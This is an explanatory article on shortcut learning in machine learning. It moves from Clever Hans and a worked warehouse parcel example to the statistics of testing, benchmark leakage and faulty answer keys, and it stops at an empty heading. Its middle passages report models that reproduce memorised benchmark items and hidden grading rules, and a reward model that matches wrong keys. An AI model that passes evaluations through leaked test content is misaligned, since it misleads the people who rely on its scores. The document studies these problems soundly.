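# Whether a model has learned the intended rule or passes tests through shortcuts

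## Rules, shortcuts and the inputs a rule covers

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Its makers have some rule in mind, and they usually judge whether the model has learned it by counting its correct answers to a set of questions. A model that follows a different rule can give the same answers to those questions and so get the same score. Psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone trained a computer, and their best-known case is a horse called Clever Hans.

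Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin who spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of numbers. By the summer of 1904, Hans was tapping out answers with his right forefoot in a courtyard, where people could watch for free. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. In September, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a statement that ruled out tricks and recommended further investigation. They took no position on whether Hans could think, but many people took the statement as proof that he could.

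Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the decisive experiments that October and November and published them in German in 1907. The English edition, *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), describes how he varied what the questioner knew. When he showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the sums knowing both numbers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that a tired or uncooperative horse would have done badly at both.

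He also varied what Hans could see. With large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had nearly hidden the effect because they did not reliably block his view. Hans kept straining to look round the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials the observers could not tell whether he had seen the questioner. He answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight, which made it appear that Hans was right a little over half the time without seeing anybody.

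Hans was responding to small movements that questioners made without knowing it. After posing a problem, a questioner bent forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number the questioner had in mind, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this explanation by deliberately producing wrong answers. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Von Osten had excused the failures with hidden cards by saying that Hans lost respect for people who did not know the answer. That does not explain these trials, because Pfungst knew the answers.

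Von Osten might have discovered for himself that Hans was not doing arithmetic. He taught in strict order and never asked a question from later in the course. Pfungst remarks that if he had, he would have found that nothing was difficult for Hans. The horse only had to wait for a jerk of the questioner's head, so the logarithm of 1000 was no harder for him than two plus two. A right answer to a question nobody had taught him would have shown that he was not relying on his lessons.

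In machine learning, the horse gives its name to the Clever Hans effect, which *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) defines as a model performing well by exploiting unintended features that happen to go with the right labels. Animal researchers still take precautions against giving unintended cues. In *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance*, a learning experiment with sixteen horses, an animal trainer watched the other experimenters' posture and gaze for the first six horses.

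### Rules as functions

To compare what the designers want with what the model does, it helps to have exact terms. The *population*, X, is the full set of inputs on which the intended rule should hold; suppose that it is finite. The *intended rule* is a function f that gives every input x in X the label that the designers want. The model has a function of its own, g, which gives every x the label that the model actually produces. This is the model's *decision rule*. (The notation assumes one label per input. For a system that answers differently on different days, somebody has to fix its settings, or settle on its most frequent answer, before there is a g to speak of.) The *disagreement set* contains the inputs on which the two functions differ:

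D = {x ∈ X : f(x) ≠ g(x)}

A rule's accuracy on the population X is 1 − |D|/|X|, where D is its disagreement set, the members of X on which it differs from the intended rule, and the bars denote the number of members. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that agrees with the intended rule on the usual test items but not on the whole population.

For Hans, an input includes the spoken sum, who is asking, what that person knows and whether the horse can see him. Von Osten wanted Hans to learn arithmetic (f), but Hans learned to start tapping when the questioner bent forward and stop when the questioner's head jerked up (g). In the ordinary courtyard show, f and g gave the same number of taps. When Pfungst hid the card from the questioner or the questioner from the horse, they differed except by chance. Those situations belong in the population of inputs because a horse that can add can do so even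 when the questioner doesn't know the answer.

The intended rule, f, can't be determined from the horse or the list of right answers alone. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For example, a mare called Rosa performed a similar act in a Berlin vaudeville theatre. Her exhibitor ended each answer by bending forward, and for him, obeying that signal was the intended rule.

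*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar definition. In the notation above, a model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept when g ≠ f but g agrees with f on every question in S, a set of questions that a human could get right only by understanding the concept. On this account, exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a good exam contains a question to catch each of them. A system that misunderstands in some other way can pass the same exam.

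### A warehouse with 1,024 kinds of parcel

Suppose a warehouse describes each parcel by ten yes/no attributes. Attribute 1 is whether the parcel is foreign. Attributes 2 to 6 are whether it carries each of five certificates. Attributes 7 to 10 cover properties that should make no difference, such as whether it is heavy or fragile. There are therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of parcel, which together are the population.

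The intended rule is to inspect foreign parcels unless they carry all five certificates, and to let everything else through. The shortcut is to inspect every foreign parcel.

| Parcels | Number of kinds | Intended rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 512 | let through | let through |
| Foreign, at least one certificate missing | 496 | inspect | inspect |
| Foreign, all five certificates | 16 | let through | inspect |

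The bottom row has 16 kinds of parcel because four attributes can still vary once a parcel is foreign and has its five certificates, and 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut and the rule disagree only on those 16 kinds, so the shortcut is right on 1 − 16/1,024 of the population, or 98.4%. But it is wrong on every exempt foreign parcel, so collecting all five certificates doesn't help the sender.

The 98.4% gives the size of D but not which kinds of parcel are in it. Another sorter might handle foreign parcels perfectly but stop domestic ones that carry all five certificates. It would also err on exactly 16 kinds and score 98.4%, but its mistakes would affect entirely different customers.

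The first of these rules is a shortcut only if the word is defined by labels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. Some definitions are based on features, the parts of the input that a model uses. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning as relying on a spurious feature, one that adds information about the right answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not once the model is in use. That definition covers Hans in spirit, with the questioner's posture as the spurious feature. It does not cover the parcel sorter, because foreign origin is a proper ground for inspection and stays informative while the sorter is in use. The sorter goes wrong because it ignores five other attributes that it needs.

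A definition by labels covers both cases, and anyone with the correct labels can check it by counting. Geirhos and colleagues come close to this definition because they sort decision rules by the kinds of test each rule passes.

The label definition can, however, miss a model that uses the wrong feature and never makes a mistake. This cannot happen in the warehouse as described, because the population contains every combination of attributes. If the sorter's answer for some parcel changes when only "fragile" changes, the sorter is wrong about one of the two versions, since the intended rule gives both the same label. Both versions are in the population, so the one it gets wrong is in D. The argument fails where attributes always occur together. If every foreign parcel, and no other, had a yellow sticker, a sorter could use the sticker instead of the country of origin and have an empty disagreement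 set.

### Training items, test items and the population

*Training items* are the inputs whose labels shape the model. The warehouse might take them from its log of past inspections. If the staff randomly set aside part of the log before training, that part supplies the *held-out items*, and a held-out test measures how well the model does on them. The test is mainly meant to catch memorisation, since a model that had only stored its training items would have no stored answers for new ones. Geirhos and colleagues describe a fictional pupil, Bob, who learns a history chapter by rote and does very well in an exam that covers only that chapter.

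A *benchmark* is a fixed, published collection of items that people use to compare models. For the warehouse, it might be a list of labelled parcels that a trade association publishes for every vendor of sorting machines. The association decides which parcels are worth including.

Unlike all of these, the population contains every kind of parcel exactly once, however often that kind arrives. Suppose the warehouse has never handled a foreign parcel with all five certificates. Then its log contains none, and neither the training items nor the held-out items can include one. The population still contains the 16 kinds of such parcel, and the intended rule applies to the first one that arrives.

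### Three questions about a model

A high score can lead people to confuse three questions: whether the model labels the tested items correctly, whether it labels the whole population correctly, and whether it uses the intended rule or some other method that gives the same labels.

If its answer key is correct, a test shows whether a model is right on the tested items. The model gets every item right exactly when none of them lies in its disagreement set. The parcel shortcut therefore gets a perfect score on any test that includes none of the 16 exempt foreign kinds, and the largest such test has 1,008 different items. A random draw would almost certainly not produce that test, but it shows that even a perfect score on a large test doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the intended rule.

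To answer for the whole population, we need either the model's label for every member or an argument that extends the results from tested members to untested ones. With only 1,024 kinds of parcel, we can collect every label in an afternoon. The right labels are also easy to specify, because the manager can write the intended rule in one sentence. Few real tasks are this simple. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people mostly cannot formalise the intended solution to a complex problem, which is why they turn to machine learning.

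Even if a model labels every input correctly, the labels don't show how it got them. A *lookup list* with 1,024 entries, one per kind of parcel, always gives the same answer as the intended rule, so its g equals f and its disagreement set is empty. Yet it contains only individual entries and no general rule about certificates. An *extensional check* is any check that compares answers with correct labels and ignores how the answers were produced, so it cannot distinguish the list from a sorter that examines origin and then certificates. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about Hans, whose correct answers confirmed the output but gave no information about how he arrived at it. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish the walls of a maze by colour but were in fact smelling the paint. The story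 rests on a colleague's recollection, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. As long as each colour had its own smell, counting correct turns could not have shown whether the rats were using colour or smell.

A model that applies the intended rule without slips is right on the whole population of inputs, and therefore on any test taken from it. If a model fails such a test, it is not right on the whole population and is not applying the intended rule without slips. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model is right on the whole population, and even a model that is could be using a different rule. Pfungst was able to show from behavior alone that the horse Hans was not doing arithmetic, because he found situations in which a horse doing arithmetic would have tapped a different number than Hans did.

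If the population includes every input the system will ever receive, a warehouse can reasonably care only that the labels are right, whether a list or a rule produced them. The difference matters when the population grows. Suppose the warehouse begins to accept refrigerated parcels and records refrigeration as an eleventh attribute, which brings the number of kinds to 2,048. A sorter that works from origin and certificates handles the new kinds without any change, but the lookup list has no entries for refrigerated parcels.

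## What a score on sampled items shows

Testers can rarely collect a model's label for every input, so they check some and extend the result to the rest. If they pick those inputs at random, they can use statistics to work out how far they can extend it.

Suppose the warehouse manager draws parcels at random and compares the sorter's labels with her own. The share of mistakes in her sample estimates the share in the full set she drew from, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. She doesn't need to know anything about the sorter, which could be a neural network, a lookup list or a coin toss, because the estimate relies only on the randomness of her draw. She must finalize the sorter before she draws, since anybody who has seen the sample could adjust the sorter to pass it.

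The estimate applies only to the population sampled. The manager estimates the share of kinds that the sorter gets wrong if she draws evenly from the 1,024 kinds, and the share of arriving parcels that it gets wrong if she draws from the conveyor belt. The shortcut of inspecting every foreign parcel is right on 98.4% of kinds, but on only 80% of arrivals at a depot where a fifth of the arriving parcels are foreign with all five certificates.

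### A perfect score on random items

If a sorter errs on a random parcel with probability p, it gets n random parcels right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A sorter with an error rate above 3/n would therefore get all n parcels right less than 5% of the time, so statisticians take 3/n as the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

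The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the chance that this particular sorter errs less than 3% of the time. That chance also depends on how common bad sorters are, which the test doesn't measure.

When the population is finite and the size of the disagreement set is known, we can calculate exactly how often a sample misses it. Let the population have N members and the disagreement set d, and draw n different items at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N, and C(N − d, n) of them avoid the disagreement set. The chance of a perfect score is therefore

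C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

For the parcel shortcut, N = 1,024 and d = 16.

| Random parcels tested | Chance that the shortcut gets all of them right |
|---|---|
| 20 | 73% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 174 | just under 5% |
| 255 | just under 1% |

With 173 parcels, the chance is still slightly above 5%, so 174 is the smallest sample that brings it below. The 3/n rule gives a larger sample, 192, because it does not include the size of the population. When parcels are drawn without repeats, each draw leaves fewer to choose from.

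Detecting rarer mistakes takes much larger samples. If a sorter is wrong about only one kind of parcel, the formula reduces to 1 − n/N, and the manager has to test 973 of the 1,024 kinds to bring the chance of missing the mistake below 5%, which is only 51 fewer than testing them all.

### Average performance and correctness on every input

A 1.6% error rate may be acceptable for a sorter, but it could break a warehouse's promise that every sender with five certificates will avoid inspection. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) separates the claim that errors are rare from the claim that they never happen, and shows that a limited number of tests can support the first much more easily than the second.

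The paper's results on average performance start with ordinary random sampling, which works for any model, and extend it to several settings at once. Suppose the warehouse company wants an error rate for each of its depots. If the depots handle entirely different parcels, tests at one provide no information about the others, so the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of depots. If they handle the same kinds in different proportions, one set of tests can serve all of them. For the depot where a fifth of arrivals are exempt foreign parcels, an evenly drawn test set contains too few of those parcels, because they are only 16 of the 1,024 kinds. The manager can correct for this by counting each of their results 12.8 times and every other result about 0.81 times. Those few results then carry about a fifth of the total weight, which makes the estimate noisier, and by the paper's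 bound she needs roughly 3.2 times as many tests for the same guarantee.

Correctness on every input is harder to establish. With no restriction on what the model can be, any test results also fit a second model that gives the same answers on the tested inputs and arbitrary answers elsewhere. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's Theorem 3.10 shows that the problem remains even if the tester knows the model is simple.

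In the theorem, n is the number of yes/no attributes of an input, so there are 2ⁿ inputs, which we can number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The correct label is 0 for all of them, and a model errs wherever it outputs 1. The tester makes at most T queries and may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. She must then say how many inputs the model gets wrong, to within M of the true number. According to the theorem, if

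T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2)

then no method of testing can do this with a success rate of at least two thirds for every model in the class. The class consists of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, up to a given size.

The proof sets the tester a game against one of two kinds of model. A fair coin decides which kind she gets:

1. On heads, the model never errs. On tails, it errs on one block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, and the position of the block is random.
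2. Suppose first that the tester follows a fixed procedure. As long as every answer is correct, she has no reason to change course, so she asks the same list of at most T questions whichever way the coin fell.
3. A random block contains any one of those inputs with probability of about (2M + 1)/2ⁿ. The chance that it contains at least one of them is therefore at most about T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, and the condition keeps this to a quarter.
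4. So with a probability of about three quarters, the block contains none of the inputs she asks about. She then sees only correct answers on heads and on tails, and has to give the same estimate in both cases.
5. The true number of errors is 0 on heads and 2M + 1 on tails. No estimate is within M of both, so hers is wrong for at least one side of the coin.
6. She therefore fails with a probability of at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than a third.

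The quarter is slightly too low, because a block cannot start right at the end of the row and so has fewer than 2ⁿ possible positions, but the gap between 3/8 and 1/3 is large enough to cover the error. Choosing questions at random doesn't help the tester either. A random procedure is a mixture of fixed ones, so if each fixed procedure fails this often in the coin game, the mixture does too. It must then fail more than a third of the time on at least one model.

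With n = 20 and M = 128, there are 1,048,576 inputs, and the faulty block contains 257 of them. The condition allows T to be as large as 1,020, so a tester with 1,020 queries can't reliably distinguish a model that is always right from one that is wrong on 257 inputs. These numbers only illustrate the condition, because the theorem is asymptotic. It holds for sufficiently large n and for circuits whose size is at least an unspecified constant times n. The probability argument works just as well at n = 20, but the claim that the faulty model fits within the size limit needs a large n.

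That model is simple. It only has to check whether an input's number is at least the start of the block and at most the end. The parcel shortcut has the same form. If we write each parcel's ten attributes as binary digits, with 1 for yes, the exempt foreign parcels run from 1111110000 to 1111111111, or 1,008 to 1,023, which is a block of 16 at the end of the row.

The theorem is consistent with the 3/n rule. After 1,020 random inputs without a mistake, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.29% on the error rate, or about 3,080 of the 1,048,576 inputs. A model that errs on 257 is below that limit. The test correctly shows that the model is rarely wrong, but it doesn't rule out errors.

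A tester in practice may find faults more easily than the proof implies. The proof places the faulty block at random, but a warehouse manager knows that exemptions are likely to contain mistakes and can check them first. The theorem also covers only circuits tested from the outside. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski expect similar limits for neural networks, including the transformers behind today's language models, but don't prove them.

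### When a few tests are enough

The same paper gives an example in which random testing works very well. A parity rule counts how many of a chosen set of attributes are "yes" and gives one label if the count is odd and the other if it is even. With ten attributes there are 1,024 such rules, one for each possible set. Suppose the warehouse wants its sorter to follow a particular parity rule and knows that it follows some parity rule, though perhaps the wrong one.

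Any wrong parity rule mislabels exactly half of all parcels. It must differ from the correct rule on at least one attribute, which one rule uses and the other ignores. If we pair up parcels that differ only in that attribute, the two parcels in each pair get different labels under one rule and the same label under the other, so the rules agree on one parcel and disagree on the other. Each random test therefore has an even chance of exposing a wrong rule, and the chance that 20 random tests all miss it is less than one in a million. The manager could also identify the rule with ten well-chosen tests, by sending through ten parcels, each with only one attribute set to "yes" and a different one each time, and seeing which of them get the "odd" label.

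The parcel shortcut is right on 98.4% of parcels and passes 20 random tests 73% of the time. What a perfect score on those tests shows depends on what the manager knew beforehand. If the manager knew that the sorter had to follow a parity rule, the shortcut is already ruled out, because the sorter's accuracy must be either 100% or 50%. Without that knowledge, the sorter could still be using the shortcut.

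A limited test can therefore establish which rule a model has learned if something connects the tested inputs with the untested ones. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski call this connection "structure" and recommend that anyone certifying a capability state the assumptions behind the certificate. For a parity rule, the assumption can be stated in one sentence. It is much harder to say which decision rules a large neural network might have learned, and a score on random items doesn't provide that information.

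### Why a benchmark is not a random sample

All of this assumes that the items were drawn at random and that the answer key is correct. A benchmark often meets neither condition. People choose its items, often without random sampling.

"Accuracy on a benchmark" has two meanings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions could have produced a different score. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

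An estimate of generalized accuracy treats the questions as a random sample from that wider population, but often they aren't one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports figures from *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues. Of the benchmarks in those papers, 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking items that are easy to get. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A narrow error bar around a score from a convenience sample can be misleading, because it accounts for random sampling error but not for bias in how the items were chosen.

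#### Test items in the training data

Publishing a random sample can also undermine its guarantee, which requires that nobody fits the model to the sample. Anyone can train on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident. Suppose the trade association publishes 174 randomly chosen parcels with their labels. A sorter could store those labels and let all other parcels through. It would get a perfect score on the sample but be wrong on about 412 of the 1,024 kinds, because the sample would contain only about 84 of the 496 kinds that need inspection.

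*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured benchmark leakage in four public base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. After one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example". The study counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer exactly, except for capitalization and spacing.

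By that standard, 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1% and 0.8%. The study then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's fell from 77.95 to 76.48.

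The adjusted scores can understate or overstate what the models can do. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66, but a model that has memorised a programming problem may also be able to solve it, and the adjustment gives it no credit for that. A model can also benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it word for word, and the strict matching rule does not catch this. The results do show that, for most HumanEval problems, ERNIE's original scores don't show whether the model recalled the answer or solved the problem.

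The study also looked for leaked grading rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model that carries out computer tasks. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden test checks that each voice stays within a certain range. The task doesn't give the ranges, but when the experimenters asked the model to list its instructions, it listed all four. Across 66 tasks, an automatic judge found at least one apparent hidden rule in the model's lists for 34 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. The judge may have made mistakes, and some rules might be guessable from the task, but it seems unlikely that the model guessed all four vocal ranges correctly.

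Keeping test items secret makes it much harder to fit a model to them, but it doesn't change how people choose the items. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

#### Mistakes in the answer key

A score measures agreement with an answer key, and the key can be wrong. Suppose the trade association's list contains an exempt foreign parcel wrongly marked "inspect". The shortcut gets the point for that parcel, and a sorter that follows the intended rule loses it. With enough entries like this, the shortcut would score higher than the intended rule.

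Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items, using answers from 114 models. Item response theory comes from the study of human exams. It estimates the ability θ of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In their version, the probability that a model matches the key on a question is

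c + (u − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The lower limit c relates to guessing. The upper limit u is the probability that an extremely strong model matches the key. On a question with a correct key, stronger models match the key more often. If the key is wrong, they tend to match it less often, because they increasingly give the right answer. Land and Bikel therefore fitted every question twice, once with u = 1 and once with u = 0, and flagged the questions that the second version explained better.

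The method flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong answer key or no single defensible answer. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 decide which keys were wrong by combining the verdicts of several strong models. The check is therefore only partly independent of the method, since both rely on strong models being right when they disagree with the key. Some errors were already in earlier collections from which benchmark makers had copied questions.

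Wrong answer keys can also help reveal problems with a model's score. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. A model that judged the answers on their merits should mostly disagree with those keys. Skywork-Reward may have seen the test data, or its training may have favoured patterns specific to that benchmark. Land and Bikel say the responses alone aren't enough to tell which. Either way, its high benchmark score is weaker evidence that it follows the intended rule.

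Programming benchmarks use automated tests to grade solutions, and those tests are sometimes faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 problems in a benchmark of real software bugs, choosing ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject working solutions. That figure doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI looked where faults were most likely. The paper recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

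Many of those faults make a good model look worse than it is. Tests that check too little are more worrying for the question of shortcuts, because they let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro named this as the main problem in 9.4% of its tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%. A pass on those tasks doesn't even show that the model got the tested item right.

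### Estimating a full score from a few questions

Running every question on a large benchmark is expensive, so some statisticians have worked on estimating the full score from fewer questions. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat the benchmark as a finite population and don't assume that its questions represent anything beyond it. They estimate the share of its N questions that a new model would get right if it answered all of them.

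Their method uses results from older models to predict how the new one will do. For each question j, it calculates a probability p_j that the new model will answer correctly. It then picks a question at random, giving each a probability q_j that tends to be higher where the answer would be more informative. Let z_j be 1 if the model gets the chosen question right and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from that question is

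(average of all the predictions) + (z_j − p_j) / (N · q_j)

The second term corrects the predictions. Dividing by q_j adjusts for some questions being more likely to be chosen than others, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. The method updates its predictions after each answer and finally averages the estimates from all the questions asked.

The parcels show how the correction works. Suppose the benchmark contains all 1,024 kinds, and the method predicts a 50% chance of success on each of the 16 exempt foreign kinds and certain success on the rest. The average prediction is 99.2%. For simplicity, the predictions stay fixed, and half the questions, on average, go to the exempt kinds. The shortcut gets all of those wrong, and each gives an estimate of 97.7%. It gets the others right, as predicted, and each gives an estimate of 99.2%. The average of the two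 estimates is 98.4%, which is the shortcut's true score.

In experiments with about 2,200 newer models, the method needed far fewer questions than ordinary random sampling. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, 1,500 questions gave an interval as narrow as a random sample of about 7,500 would have given. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point with only a few hundred questions. The method depends on having plenty of results from older models, and most of its advantage disappeared when only 0.1% of those results were available.

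The guarantee for the intervals is asymptotic, so with a limited number of questions they can miss the true score too often when mistakes are rare and in unexpected places. The other sorter scores 98.4%, and its 16 mistakes are all on domestic parcels. In the simplified example, the predictions direct the method towards the wrong parcels, and there is a 45% chance that 100 questions include none of the mistakes. The estimate is then close to 100%, with a narrow interval that excludes the true score. Wu, Nair and Candès also tried a standard bound that holds for any number of questions, but with 1,200 questions its margin was 1.57 on either side of the estimate, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1.

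Some methods estimate a score with even less testing of the model. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) defines *benchmark prediction* as estimating a model's score from whatever test results are available. In the hardest case, the model has not answered any questions from the task, and the estimate comes from its answers on other tasks and from other models' answers on this one. Such an estimate can be good enough for deciding which models to test further, but it can't reveal a mistake that only this model makes.

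Even a perfect estimate of the score would not identify the model's decision rule. There are about 6 × 10³⁴ ways to choose which 16 of the 1,024 kinds of parcel a model gets wrong, and each gives a different decision rule with the same score of 98.4%.

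## How a shortcut passes a held-out test

A held-out test is a random sample of the collected data, and those data may contain no input on which the model's rule and the intended rule give different answers. In that case, a larger test drawn from the same data won't reveal the shortcut.

Suppose the warehouse has a log of 100,000 past parcels, all correctly labelled, and no foreign sender has yet obtained all five certificates. The shortcut of inspecting every foreign parcel then passes the held-out test as follows:

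1. In the log, every foreign parcel has the label "inspect" and every domestic parcel has the label "let through". Origin alone predicts the label perfectly.
2. The staff set aside 20,000 parcels at random as held-out items. These come from the same log, so origin predicts their labels perfectly too.
3. Training adjusts the sorter until its answers match the labels of the other 80,000 parcels. The sorter can manage this with origin, which is one attribute, or with origin and the certificates, which are six. Training tends to favour the easier option.
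4. The manager runs the held-out test. The shortcut gets all 20,000 parcels right, and so would the intended rule.

By the 3/n rule, the manager can estimate that the error rate is below 0.015%, which is correct for parcels like those in the log. Across all 1,024 kinds of parcel, the shortcut's error rate is 1.6%, about a hundred times that limit. The shortcut would also get a perfect score on 20 million parcels held out from a larger log with the same gap.

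Unlike a memorised list, the shortcut works on kinds of foreign parcel that were not in the training data, as long as they lack a certificate.

The log fixes the correct label for at most 1,008 kinds of parcel, leaving at least 16 that could have either label. So at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536 decision rules fit the log perfectly, and only one of them is the intended rule. Which one the sorter ends up with depends on how it learns.

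A shortcut can also pass despite a few mistakes. If one logged parcel in 1,000 were foreign and had all five certificates, the held-out test would contain about 20 such parcels, and the shortcut would score about 99.9%. A manager who saw only that score might well approve the sorter.

### Stars, moons and hospital scans

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped decision rules by the data on which they work. They call data that differ systematically from the training data "out-of-distribution." The parcel rules below illustrate each group.

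| Group | Where the rule works | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Not even on the training items | Inspect heavy parcels |
| Overfitting solution | Training items only | Inspect only the foreign kinds that appeared in training |
| Shortcut | Training and held-out items, but not out-of-distribution items | Inspect every foreign parcel |
| Intended solution | All of these | Inspect foreign parcels unless they have all five certificates |

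The shortcut fails the held-out test only if the test includes kinds of foreign parcels that were missing from training. In the warehouse example, the test would have to include exempt foreign parcels. The shortcut would still score 100% on a new batch with more domestic parcels.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the taxonomy by training a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using location.

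At least three rules would have passed the first test. A network could use shape, location or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended feature, though most people would assume it was. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location, because it applies the same small filters all over an image.

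Their review also collects real cases. In one, a classifier seemed able to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image. Combined with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, this gave fairly good predictions. Held-out scans from the original hospitals would contain the same tokens, so testing on them could not expose the problem.

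BERT, an early language model, had a similar problem with a dataset of arguments. The presence of the word "not" was enough to pick the correct line of argument more often than chance. After researchers removed such cues from the dataset, BERT's performance dropped to chance.

### Why training favours the easier feature

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the warehouse log, origin alone and origin combined with certificates both predict the label perfectly, but origin alone is more available because the sorter only has to read one attribute.

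In images, size can make a feature more available. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network, ResNet-18, on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape helped predict the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label more reliably. They suggest this may help explain why image models often use the background instead of the object in front of it.

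One explanation for the preference is the way networks correct their errors. A classifier usually learns by reducing its cross-entropy loss, which for one item is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two possible labels, the correction to the model's output has size 1 − p. An untrained sorter gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5, so the correction is about 0.5. Once the sorter can use origin to raise that probability to 0.99, the correction is only 0.01. Each parcel then has about a fiftieth of its earlier influence, so further training does little to teach the sorter about certificates.

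Researchers call this *gradient starvation*. The gradient is the set of corrections that training applies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses gradient starvation to explain why image networks can learn to depend on coarse patterns and neglect fine detail. It also describes a second explanation, the volume hypothesis. Of all the possible network settings that fit the training data, far more may produce simple rules than complex ones. That would explain why training methods that don't use gradients also tend to find simple rules.

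#### Shortcuts as short descriptions

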